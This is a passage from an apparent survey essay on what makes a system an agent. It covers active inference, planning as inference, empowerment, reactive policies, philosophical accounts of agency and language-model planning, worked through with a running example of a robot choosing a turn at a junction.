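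The simplest creature expects to be surrounded by food. It can "run" (swim straight on) or "tumble" (set off in a random new direction). It runs if its latest sample contains more food than the one before and tumbles if it contains less, which usually takes it towards food. It also selects between two "policies", but only by comparing the present with the moment before, so a small random drop in its readings can make it tumble out of a good patch.

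Another creature also has an internal clock and a model with several levels, the higher ones tracking slower changes. It lives in a fluid that gets thicker on cold nights, when swimming takes more energy. In time it learns to rest at night and to slow down before the temperature falls. It predicts the future and prepares for it, but it does not consider what would happen if it acted differently. If its environment suddenly changed, as when a traveller leaves a European winter for an Australian summer, it would adjust only slowly.

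The third creature can evaluate the expected free energy of its plans under different conditions. Suppose sunlight dries up patches of food. Before it tumbles, this creature can imagine tumbling in a world with a lot of scattered sunlight and in one with very little. If its own world is more like the sunny one, tumbling is risky, and the creature does better to stay in the shade until food is nearly gone. It can also act to find out which world it is in. Corcoran and colleagues call this counterfactual active inference and propose it as the mark of cognition, because the creature can detach itself from the present and consider alternatives.

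The creature with the clock is the most useful of the three for understanding the role of the latent plan. It shows that a system can have a world model and even foresight without choosing between futures. The creature lacks a model of how the future depends on its own actions.

Corcoran and colleagues also include in this capacity the ability to look back at a bad decision and work out how a different choice would have turned out. Expected free energy doesn't require this ability, and a creature could imagine the results of its future plans without it.

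Their criterion is also for cognition, not agency, since they call all three creatures agents, including the one that only runs and tumbles. Other active-inference researchers may agree about what the third creature can do but use "agent" more narrowly.

Corcoran and colleagues are cautious about applying the scheme to real organisms. *E. coli* combine information from several senses and respond to regular patterns in their environment, so even they may be more complex than the scheme's simplest creature. Corcoran and colleagues cite evidence for the counterfactual creature from rodents, crows and their relatives, and primates. They also warn that a system may behave as if it minimised free energy without performing that computation. A successful active-inference model of an animal's behaviour would therefore not by itself show that the animal compares its options by predicting their consequences.

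## Is a latent policy variable necessary or sufficient for agency?

The argument for the criterion requires a latent plan whose probability depends on its expected consequences. Some systems meet this condition during training but then act reactively. Others compare possible futures without treating their own plan as unknown.

### Inference that ends in a reactive policy

Control as inference is a framework that turns reinforcement learning into a problem of probabilistic inference. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, describe a standard version, which draws on a 2018 tutorial by Levine. It adds a yes-or-no variable *O* to the system's model, meaning "this step was optimal". The probability of a yes grows exponentially with the reward:

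*P*(*O* = yes | *s*, *a*) = exp(*r*(*s*, *a*))

Rewards must be zero or below for this to be a probability, which engineers can arrange by subtracting a constant. The system assumes that the answer is yes and infers which actions would explain it. Its actions are therefore latent variables whose probabilities depend on expected reward.

The result is usually an ordinary policy. Suppose the robot at the junction does this calculation during training, with the rewards halved as before, and stores the result: left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27. It then samples each turn from these probabilities. If the left-hand prize drops to 2, it still turns left 73% of the time, whereas a robot that repeated the inference with the new value would turn left only 10% of the time.

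The same inference can produce a planner or a reactive policy, depending on when the robot carries it out. Defenders of the criterion can require the system to infer its plan when it chooses an action. This excludes the stored policy, but it makes the timing of the inference matter as much as the latent variable.

In skill-discovery methods, the policy still uses the latent variable when it acts. For example, the policy in DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"; Eysenbach et al., 2018) receives a code along with the state. The algorithm draws this code at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed. A second network predicts the code from the states the policy visits, and the policy receives more reward when its code is easier to predict. Each code comes to produce a recognisable behaviour, such as running forwards.

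At the junction, one code might mean "left" and another "right", and the second network could infer from a blue wall which code the robot was using. But the robot can follow its code without predicting where either turn leads. Engineers could add a planner that predicts the results of each code and picks the best, but the predictions would then come from the planner rather than the code.

### Comparing futures without inferring a plan

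The utility-based robot computes a utility of 8 for left and 6 for right, and turns left without ever assigning a probability to the statement "I am going left". MuZero's tree search does the same on a larger scale. Both systems predict consequences and compare alternatives, so neither ability requires a posterior distribution over plans.

One could reply that MuZero's visit counts are an approximate posterior. Grill and colleagues' analysis of tree search gives this some support, since the counts balance simulated values against a prior. But if every search counts as inference, saying that a system has a latent plan only means that it plans.

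Much of the active-inference literature assumes that an agent must be uncertain about what it has already done, partly because, according to some theories of motor control, the brain doesn't use a copy of its own commands. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares simulated agents with and without this uncertainty. An action-unaware agent has no record of its actions. Its plans each cover a whole episode, including the steps already taken, so it has to infer which plan it has been following before it can decide how to continue. An action-aware agent remembers what it did and only considers future actions.

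Ten agents of each kind learned to reach a goal in a T-maze, and ten of each learned a 3 × 3 grid. They started without knowing what their actions did.

| | Action-aware | Action-unaware |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 64 plans: all ten succeed consistently from | Episode 33, with a few later drops | Episode 36 |
| Grid, 256 plans: all ten first succeed in | Episode 37 | Episode 38 |
| Belief updates about *n* past states with *m* plans | *n* | *n* × *m* |

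The action-unaware agents made a few more mistakes in the T-maze. In the grid, success later fell below 50% in some episodes, with the largest drops among the action-unaware agents. The similar results are impressive given their disadvantage, but the tasks were fairly forgiving because both environments were fully visible and deterministic. Once an agent had learned how its moves worked, it could usually infer which move it had made from its new position. The extra computation also grows quickly. With four past states and 256 plans, the action-unaware agent updates 1,024 beliefs, while the action-aware agent updates four.

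An agent that knows its own past actions can therefore plan well. This counts against requiring an agent's actions to be hidden from it, which is the defining feature of strange particles. The utility-based robot and MuZero are counterexamples to the separate requirement that an agent have a latent plan for the future. The action-aware agents are not, because they still infer which future plan to follow.

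### What type of inference is planning?

"Planning as inference" can refer to several different calculations. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares the types of inference that researchers have used and argues that planning is a distinct type.

| Type | What it computes | Problem when used for planning |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | A sum over all actions and all chance events | Favours actions with many acceptable continuations |
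| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single most probable combination of actions and events | Ignores the other ways events could turn out |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions, averaged over events | Cannot adapt to what happens on the way |
| Planning | The best policy, averaged over events | Favours gambles if it exponentiates rewards before averaging |

Marginal inference can favor the worse option. Suppose each corridor leads to a hall with ten doors. On the right, one door hides a prize of 6 and the others hide nothing. On the left, every door hides a prize of 5. A planner goes right and collects 6. Marginal inference, with rewards halved and exponentiated as before, adds up the weights of all ten doors on each side, giving e³ + 9 = 29.1 for right and 10 × e²·⁵ = 121.8 for left. The robot therefore goes left with probability 0.81.

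The tendency to gamble appears at the original junction. Earlier, the robot averaged the rewards for each turn and then exponentiated half the average, which gave left a probability of 0.73. If it exponentiates first and then averages, left gets 0.8 × e⁵ + 0.2 × e⁰ = 118.9 and right gets 0.8 × e²·⁵ + 0.2 × e⁵ = 39.4. The probability of left rises to 0.75, because after exponentiation a reward of 10 counts much more than twice as much as a reward of 5. The difference is small here but can be serious, since this robot would prefer the left turn, with its average reward of 8, to a corridor that always gives a reward of 9.5.

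This happens because the robot reasons backwards from a good result to both its own action and the state of the power. It concludes that the power is on with probability 0.998 if it turns left, and off with probability 0.75 if it turns right, as though its choice affected the power supply. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) call this problem "optimistic inference" in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. According to Millidge and colleagues, the usual remedy is to require that the system's beliefs about future states follow its model of the world, so that it can influence events only through its actions. With that restriction, the robot again turns left with probability 0.73.

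Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues control the appetite for risk with a number λ. They score a policy by

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ*R*)]

where *R* is the total reward and E is the average over chance events. Always turning left scores 9.56 at λ = 0.5, 8.65 at λ = 0.1 and 8.08 at λ = 0.01. As λ approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary average of 8.

They also prove that all the types of inference in the table maximise the same expression apart from one term, which measures uncertainty, or entropy. For planning, this term is

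*H*(*x*₁) + Σ *H*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The planning objective includes uncertainty about the starting state and about where each action leads, but not about which action the system will take. Optimizing it gives the optimal policy as a probability for each action in each state. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that this objective is equivalent to the standard variational free energy with an added correction. So planning can be a form of inference, but only with an objective adapted to planning.

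As λ approaches zero, the calculation becomes a linear program that researchers already use to solve Markov decision processes. It is then both inference about actions and ordinary optimisation, which makes it hard to distinguish agents from other systems by whether they "infer" their plans.

### Where the foresight comes from

A latent plan does not separate active inference from reinforcement learning either. Millidge and colleagues show that both active inference and control as inference can work with fixed plans or with policies. The main difference, they argue, is how each framework represents goals. Control as inference keeps goals in the separate variable *O*, so its model of the world can stay accurate. Active inference builds preferences into the observations that the system expects, which creates an incentive, absent from control as inference, to seek information. They also note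 that when no part of the state is hidden, active inference is equivalent to KL control, which Friston and colleagues classed as reactive.

The latent plan doesn't by itself supply expected free energy, the part of the calculation that concerns the future. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* describes adding expected free energy to the probabilities of plans as a design choice. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) lists a paper in which he and his colleagues proposed a different objective that they considered more principled.

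Nuijten and colleagues, in their paper on expected free energy, try to close this gap by deriving it from ordinary variational free energy. They add priors that favour

- plans that keep many future states possible;
- states that lead to predictable observations;
- observations that teach the system about its environment.

With these priors, minimising variational free energy minimises the expected free energy of the plans plus a penalty for changing beliefs, so planning follows the same principle as perception. But the priors are unusual because they depend on the beliefs that the inference is supposed to produce, and they were chosen to give this result. The foresight therefore still comes from the priors rather than the latent plan.

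*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) examines what form the plan has to take. In its test maze, a system can take a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1, at the risk of losing 1. A cue shows which of two places is the goal, but after visiting it the system continues from a random location, so the right next move depends on where it lands.

Methods that gave no value to information did not seek it. Methods whose later actions could not depend on later states could not use the information reliably. Sophisticated inference, which searches a tree of possible futures, solved the maze, and so did a method that inferred future states and actions jointly. A latent variable for a fixed sequence of actions was therefore not enough. The successful methods had to represent a different response to each possible situation, which is a policy in the usual sense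 of reinforcement learning, worked out by looking ahead. (As in the earlier T-maze tests, the comparison did not include a planner that maximises reward over its future beliefs.)

### Is the variable in the system or in the description?

A program written for active inference is the clearest case of a system that contains a latent plan. It stores the probabilities of its plans in memory, and if an engineer overwrites them, the program acts differently. Wilson and colleagues count this as an advantage because an observer can trace an action back to the beliefs and preferences that caused it. In a trained network, researchers first have to find the variable that represents the plan. Bush and colleagues found plans in a Sokoban network and showed that changing them changed its moves, but they did not show that the network assigns each plan a probability.

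The evidence for inference in strange particles is different. Friston and colleagues match the most likely path of a particle's internal states to a probability distribution over what happened outside it, and say only that the particle looks as if it infers its actions. We could similarly match each height of the mercury in a thermometer to a probability distribution over temperatures. This description would be correct, but the thermometer doesn't calculate any probabilities.

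In *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024) extend the approach to beliefs about beliefs. They describe a particle with two levels of internal states, in which the lower level affects the higher one only through the senses. The higher level then encodes beliefs about the lower one, and they call such a particle metacognitive. Their example is someone who suddenly can't taste coffee and wonders what is wrong with them. But the definition only concerns which states influence which, so it leaves open whether these "beliefs" are more than a useful description.

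*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) criticises this kind of reasoning. In statistics, where the idea originated, a Markov blanket is a set of variables in a model that, once known, makes all the others irrelevant for predicting a given part. The paper calls this a "Pearl blanket" and distinguishes it from a "Friston blanket", which is a real boundary between a system and its environment. It argues that finding a Pearl blanket is not enough to establish a Friston blanket. If the boundary exists only in a researcher's model, a latent plan derived from it may also exist only in that model.

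Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that proper use of the free energy principle does not involve confusing a model with the thing it describes. That may well be right, but a principle that only describes how we can model a particle can't show that the particle contains a latent plan.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) define an agent as a system together with an acceptable interpretation of it. An interpretation assigns a belief about a hidden world to each of the system's internal states. It is acceptable only if these beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires and the system's actions are optimal given its beliefs and some goal.

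These conditions rule out many interpretations, but they don't require a plan inside the system. A robot built to turn left every time can satisfy them. We can attribute to it a fixed belief that the power is on with probability 0.8, which makes left the best turn. That belief is correct if the power on one visit is independent of the power on the last. We could also say that the robot wants to be in the left-hand room, whatever the prize. Under the first interpretation, the left-turning robot solves the same problem as the utility-based robot without computing anything. As with other measures that depend on a frame of reference, people who agree on an interpretation can check whether it fits. To find out whether the robot considers alternatives, they would have to look inside it or change the prizes.

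### Measuring control instead

Wilson and colleagues also start from active inference, but they don't treat a latent plan as the measure of agency. They say that an agent's actions should be intentional, rational and explainable, meaning that they arise from its beliefs and desires, follow sensibly from its model of the world, and can be traced to those causes. To grade agency, they use empowerment, which measures how much control a system has over what it will observe next:

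empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *O*)

Here *I* is the mutual information between the action *A* and the next observation *O*, which is the number of bits of information the action provides about the observation. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the action, regardless of what the system would prefer to do.

In the simplified T-maze, cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a shock is on the other side. Going left or right is final, because the system then keeps making the same observation whatever it does. A third action leads to a cue, an arrow that points to the cheese.

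| Situation | What the actions can lead to | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the trap, after going left or right | The same observation every time | 0 bits |
| At the start | Left and right: cheese or shock, equally likely; cue: an arrow | 1 bit |
| After the cue | Cheese, shock or the arrow, depending on the action | 1.585 bits |

At the start, the system has three actions but only two distinguishable effects, because left and right offer the same gamble, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The cue makes all three effects different, which raises empowerment to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The system looks only one step ahead, so it visits the cue just for the information, like the short-sighted rat in the earlier T-maze. Wilson and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that exploring increases empowerment, and label the three situations low, intermediate and high agency.

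These figures measure what the system believes it could do. Wilson and colleagues distinguish this from "objective" empowerment, which uses the true effects of its actions, and from "actual" empowerment, which takes its preferences into account. A footballer in front of an open goal could kick the ball almost anywhere, but has only one option if she wants to score. Actual empowerment is an awkward measure in the maze, because a system that likes cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero.

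The results also depend on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, observations include the system's position, so every action has a distinct effect and empowerment is maximal from the start. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the system has preferences about.

A bigger problem with empowerment as a measure of agency is that it describes a system's situation better than the system itself. The same system drops from 1 bit to 0 when it steps into the trap, although the way it makes decisions hasn't changed. At our junction, objective empowerment over the reward is about 0.64 bits, and it rises to 1 bit if a meter shows whether the power is on. A utility-based robot and a robot that always turns left get the same figures, because the calculation doesn't depend on how a system chooses. Subjective empowerment at least requires a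 model of what actions lead to, but the system doesn't have to use that model to choose.

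## Can a system that only reacts be an agent?

A robot that always turns left has as much control over its reward as one that works out which turn is better. If left is the better turn, we can fairly ask what the calculation adds. Some roboticists thought it added little, and some philosophers think a system can be an agent without it.

### Competence without a plan

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against internal models in 1991. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes his view as the idea that the world is its own best model. A system that keeps sensing and responding doesn't need to store a description of its surroundings, because it can look again.

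Suppose the robot at the junction can turn back and follows two rules: try the left-hand door, and if it is shut, go right. It collects 10 whether the power is on or off, which beats the average of 8 that the utility-based robot gets from a single turn. The shut door gives the robot all the information that a belief about the power supply would have given it. But this only works because a wrong turn carries no penalty. In Sokoban, where one bad push can make a level unsolvable, a robot that learned by trying would often discover a mistake only after it could no longer undo it.

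Brooks accepted partial models of the world. He rejected explicit goals inside the machine and the detailed models of traditional AI, which keep track of every object. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review named after his paper, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him as rejecting all models.

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, kept the planner but had it work in advance. Because a planner can't commit to one course of events in an unpredictable environment, Schoppers had it prepare a reaction for every situation it could anticipate. The robot then carries out whichever part of the plan fits its current situation. If someone pushes it into the wrong corridor, it looks up what to do there instead of replanning. Its behaviour is reactive, but producing the rules required foresight. Schoppers (1989),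 in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, compares such plans with production systems, which are collections of condition–action rules.

Ginsberg (1989) objected that these tables grow too large. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are about a million situations to prepare for, and with 100 facts there are about 10³⁰. A universal plan can group situations that need the same response, so its size depends on how many can be grouped.

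*On the Size of Reactive Plans* examines plans whose size and running time both grow only polynomially with the problem. A complete universal plan is trivial to construct if either limit is dropped. It can be a full table if size doesn't matter, or a short program that searches for a solution from scratch in every situation if time doesn't matter.

That short program is a planner, even though it also gives one action for each situation. We can always write down a planner's choices as a table, so we learn little from the fact that a reactive rule *could* produce some behaviour. Adlam and colleagues' argument about lookup tables has the same limit. The size of the table is a good reason to doubt that a real system works by lookup, but it doesn't show that a system with such a table wouldn't be an agent.

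### Agency from a history of learning

Philosophers have approached the question by looking for the minimal conditions of agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that they usually start from human intentional action, which makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts instead from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, but a thermostat doesn't, because its designers connected temperature to heating.

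Butlin thinks this is too generous. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity matched pictures of pandas, so it meets Dretske's conditions too. But it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its answers have no effect on which picture comes next, and in training it received the correct label for each picture separately. Butlin therefore counts something as an agent if and only if

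- some of its outputs depend on its inputs in a way that it has at least partly learned;
- the process behind this dependence is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that it promotes some kind of feedback over whole episodes.

The original junction is too simple to meet the second condition, because each visit ends with the turn. Such problems are called bandit problems, and Butlin says that systems built for them are not generally agents.

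Suppose the robot passes a switch on its way to the junction. Pressing it gives a reward of −1 but guarantees that the power is on, and a lamp at the junction shows whether the robot has pressed it. Without discounting, pressing the switch is worth −1 + 10 = 9 and walking past is worth 8. A learner that maximized only the next reward would walk past, since 0 is more than −1. Q-learning passes the value of the open door back to the switch, so the robot learns to press it. The robot now accepts a negative reward for the sake of a later one. By Butlin's conditions it is an agent, even though it still has no model that predicts what comes later.

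Systems that learn a model and search it also qualify as agents, but a planner whose programmers supplied the model does not, because it has learned nothing. The utility-based robot therefore isn't an agent on this account if engineers typed in the payoffs and the 0.8, although the reactive robot is.

For Butlin, an agent's behaviour must have been produced by learning, but the learning doesn't have to continue. He would still count a Q-learning robot as an agent after its table is frozen, whereas Kenton and colleagues would call its training process the agent. Suppose engineers then train a network to copy the frozen robot by showing it each situation paired with the robot's choice. The network makes the same choice in every situation, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training didn't depend on the consequences of those choices.

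He considers instead defining action by what happens at the moment of choice, such as reasoning. He objects that this would make it hard to distinguish AlexNet from DQN, a deep Q-learning system that plays Atari games, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. The objection is convincing only if we already believe DQN is an agent, since someone who reserves the word "agent" for planners can accept that neither system is one.

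Butlin's account is more useful for explaining behaviour than for predicting it. The frozen robot and its copy would respond identically to any change in the building, so their histories don't help us predict what they will do. But a history can provide a standard of success. Biologists often say that a heart's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it, and this is why a heart can malfunction. Butlin argues that learning of the right kind can similarly give a whole system a goal. On this account, the robot, unlike a glacier, is failing at something if it keeps walking to an empty room.

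### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, also describes a more demanding form of agency that reactive systems lack. He argues that systems which use a model to search forward can act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. The utility-based robot represents that the left-hand door opens 80% of the time and that the prize behind it is worth 10, which are both reasons to turn left. The Q-learning robot has only the number 8, which summarises those reasons without representing them.

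Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this ability is just what psychologists call goal-directed control. Many philosophers think acting for reasons requires more. When someone reaches for a cup, their brain calculates how to move their hand, but they can't reflect on this calculation, so it seems odd to call it their reason. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in a simpler way. The robot can combine its estimate of 0.8 with a new value for the prize, which is part of what he requires of a belief, but it can't consider whether the estimate is a good reason to turn left.

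Dung treats agency as a profile with five dimensions instead of looking for a single line between agents and non-agents. The table shows how these dimensions apply to the Q-learning robot that has learned to press the switch and to a planning robot whose engineers supplied its whole model.

| Dimension | What counts towards it | Q-learning robot | Planner with a supplied model |
|---|---|---|---|
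| Goal-directedness | Goals help to predict its behaviour; it calculates the value of outcomes | Some | High |
| Autonomy | It starts acting unprompted and relies on what it has learned | High | Lower |
| Efficacy | It changes the world without human help | High | High |
| Planning | It has learned to value actions for what they make possible, over long periods | Some | None |
| Intentionality | It has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | None | None |

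The planning row looks wrong because Dung adopts Butlin's requirement of learning and counts learned sensitivity to instrumental value as a minimal form of planning. In the narrower sense of planning, which requires a system to evaluate possible futures as it chooses, the two entries would be swapped. Otherwise, the profile seems a fair description. We can use it to say that the Q-learning robot is more autonomous and the planner more goal-directed, without deciding which is more of an agent.

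*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defends the opposite view. It claims that agency is a genuine kind with one essential property, the ability to make "counterfactual models" of the outcomes of one's actions. By this standard, the Q-learning robot would not be an agent, however well it learned.

### Thin agency in projective simulation

Projective simulation, a learning model that Briegel and De las Cuevas proposed, makes the boundary between reacting and deliberating less clear. Its memory is a network of "clips", remembered fragments of what the system has perceived and done. A new percept activates one clip, which activates another with some probability, and so on until a clip triggers an action. Learning changes these probabilities. Briegel and De las Cuevas wanted a system that could recall and recombine experience without immediately acting.

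*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) discusses a simple test of the model, the invasion game. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves one place to the left or right, and the defender has to block it by moving the same way. At first the defender doesn't know what the arrows mean, so it guesses. Suppose every link from an arrow to a move starts with a weight of 1, each successful block adds 1 to the link that produced it, and the defender chooses moves with probabilities proportional to the weights. After ten successful blocks in response to the left arrow, it responds correctly to that arrow with probability 11/12, or about 0.92.

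In this version, each arrow leads directly to a move, so the defender is reactive. Räz still attributes a rudimentary agency to it, in a thin sense that doesn't require reasons or intentions. He argues that an agent must control what it does, and that it has this control only if the mechanism behind its behaviour is its own. A mechanism that designers fixed in advance belongs to them, but one that the system shapes by learning from the results of its behaviour is the system's own. Behaviour that merely depends on the past isn't enough, since the stiffness of a rusty hinge also depends on its past.

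van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a similar threshold. For them, an agent's history, its adaptable repertoire and its surroundings must always influence both its actions and its goals.

*How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* presents projective simulation as an example of a "deliberating agent". Here, "deliberating" means that the system develops its own responses instead of following programmed ones. This is a weaker sense of deliberation than planning. A walk through a larger network of memories may pass through fragments of possible futures, but in the simple version the walk ends at the first action it reaches, without comparing the outcomes of different actions.

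### What a versatile policy has to contain

Richens and colleagues ask what a system must have learned to be competent at many tasks, whether or not we call it an agent. They consider environments with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Instead of rewards, the agent receives a goal, such as reaching a room eventually or doing something on the next step. Goals can include sequences and alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

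An agent here is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. It has to satisfy one condition for every goal up to depth *n*:

*P*(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × *P*(success under the best possible policy)

δ is the failure rate. If the best policy would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent chooses actions, so a reactive policy can satisfy it.

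Richens and colleagues prove that for any *n* above 1, such a policy determines an approximate model of the environment. For each transition with true probability *P*, someone who can query the policy can work out an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives a procedure for doing this that requires only giving the agent different goals and watching what it does. Suppose we want to know how often the left-hand door opens, but we can only observe a robot that is good at many goals in this building. We treat the power as random, so that the robot sees everything there is to see.

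1. We ask the robot to turn left on ten visits, and to find the door open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. It may pursue either alternative, but each begins with a different move, so its first move reveals which one it has chosen.
2. We repeat the request with larger and larger values of *r*.
3. We note where the robot switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*".

At *r* = 7, "more than 7" succeeds with probability 0.68, so a perfect robot chooses it. At *r* = 8, "at most 8" succeeds with probability 0.62, so the robot switches to that. The switch shows that the door opens with a probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 visits, the same method narrows the range to 0.794 to 0.804.

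A less reliable robot makes the result less precise. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could still choose "more than 8", because that option's probability, 0.38, is more than half of the other option's, 0.62. It might then switch only at 9. The table gives the theorem's limit on the error when the true probability is 0.8.

| Maximum goal depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
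| 100 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best policy must contain quite an accurate model if it does that well on very deep goals. For nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*. The error can still be large relative to the probability of a rare event. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the limit on the error at depth 100 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the model may contain almost no information about it.

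The result doesn't extend to goals that an agent must achieve with its next step. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that the policy of an agent that is perfect at such goals puts no limits on any transition probability. If a robot turns left to reach a room in one step, we learn that left is at least as likely as right to lead there, but either probability, taken alone, could still be anything from 0 to 1. The utility-based robot uses a model to choose its single turn, but we couldn't prove this from its competence at single turns.

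Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. At every depth tested, each agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√*n* as the goal depth *n* that the agents could handle increased. This suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice, though only for environments as small and simple as this one.

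### Containing a model and using one

The theorem doesn't show that versatile agents plan. Suppose a robot answers the questions about the door from a stored list, with one entry for each *r* from 0 to 10. We can infer from where the entries change that the door opens about 80% of the time, but the robot only looks up an entry and never predicts what the door will do. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. To find out whether a network uses its model to plan, researchers have to look inside the network, as they did with the Sokoban and chess networks.

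Still, this result is stronger than some earlier ones that sound similar. Richens and colleagues argue that the "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, though it is often taken to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. A policy that takes the same action in every state would be deterministic too. Other theorems show that a rational agent behaves as if it had beliefs about the world, but those beliefs need not be true, whereas the model that Richens and colleagues recover has to match the real environment.

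The theorem also somewhat weakens Brooks's case against explicit models. A designer can leave out an explicit model, but a system that becomes good at long and varied tasks will have learned the same information anyway. However, Brooks's robots didn't have to pursue whatever goal someone gave them, and the theorem doesn't apply to a robot that does only a few things well. It also doesn't apply to a robot that learns each new task by trial and error, because the agent in the theorem has to succeed without practice.

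The assumptions also exclude Sokoban levels, because after a bad push the player may never get back to the earlier position. They exclude partly observable environments too, which include most real ones, and Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible there. The agent doesn't need to handle every possible goal, though, because the proof uses only *n* composite goals for an agent of depth *n*.

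Richens and Everitt (2024) showed earlier that an agent which can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a lamp lights up in the same instant as the left-hand door unlocks. Either the lock switches on the lamp, or a sensor beside the lamp detects its light and releases the lock. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so a robot can pursue any goal in the building without knowing which is true. If someone removes the bulb, the door will still unlock in the first case but stay locked in the second, so the robot must know how the lamp and the lock are connected to choose well straight after the change.

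## Do language-model agents plan, reason counterfactually and pursue goals?

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Engineers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to an environment. The model writes an action, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the text. Developers first train such models on human writing and then usually train them further, often by reinforcement learning on their own answers and actions.

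In the terms of reinforcement learning, the model is a policy that gives a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a language model controls the robot at the junction, and its prompt contains the payoffs. There are three places where planning could happen:

- In the text: the model writes out 8 for left and 6 for right before it answers.
- In a separate program: the model passes the problem to a planner and reports the result.
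- Inside the network: the model writes only "left", but its internal activity has already represented what the turn leads to.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning in the text explicit and planning inside the network implicit. Other researchers call the second kind latent planning. Finding it requires the same kinds of probes and interventions as finding planning in the Sokoban and chess networks.

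### Planning in the text or with a separate program

A classical planning problem gives a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions with known effects, such as loading a package onto a truck. The solution is a sequence of actions, which a program can check. Language models used to be very bad at this. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reports that GPT-3.5 solved none of the test problems, but that newer models such as GPT-5 do about as well as specialised planning programs. Of 360 problems based on those of the latest International Planning Competition, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best planning program solved 234.

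The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. In another test, the descriptions contained no meaningful names, so a model could not use what it knew about trucks and packages. Scores fell, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still competed with the best planning programs. Familiar words seem to help the models somewhat, but they can't explain most of Gemini's success.

A language model can also describe a problem in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, and leave the search for a solution to a classical planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models with and without a PDDL pipeline on four problem sets from PlanBench, a planning benchmark.

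| Model | Success alone | Success with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Much lower than with the pipeline | 100% on three sets, over 90% on the fourth |
| Gemini 3 Flash | About 97% | About 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |

A system that includes a classical planner does plan, because the planner searches through possible sequences of actions. But the language model may mostly be translating. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded equally often with and without the pipeline, so we can't infer from a high score what did the planning, or how.

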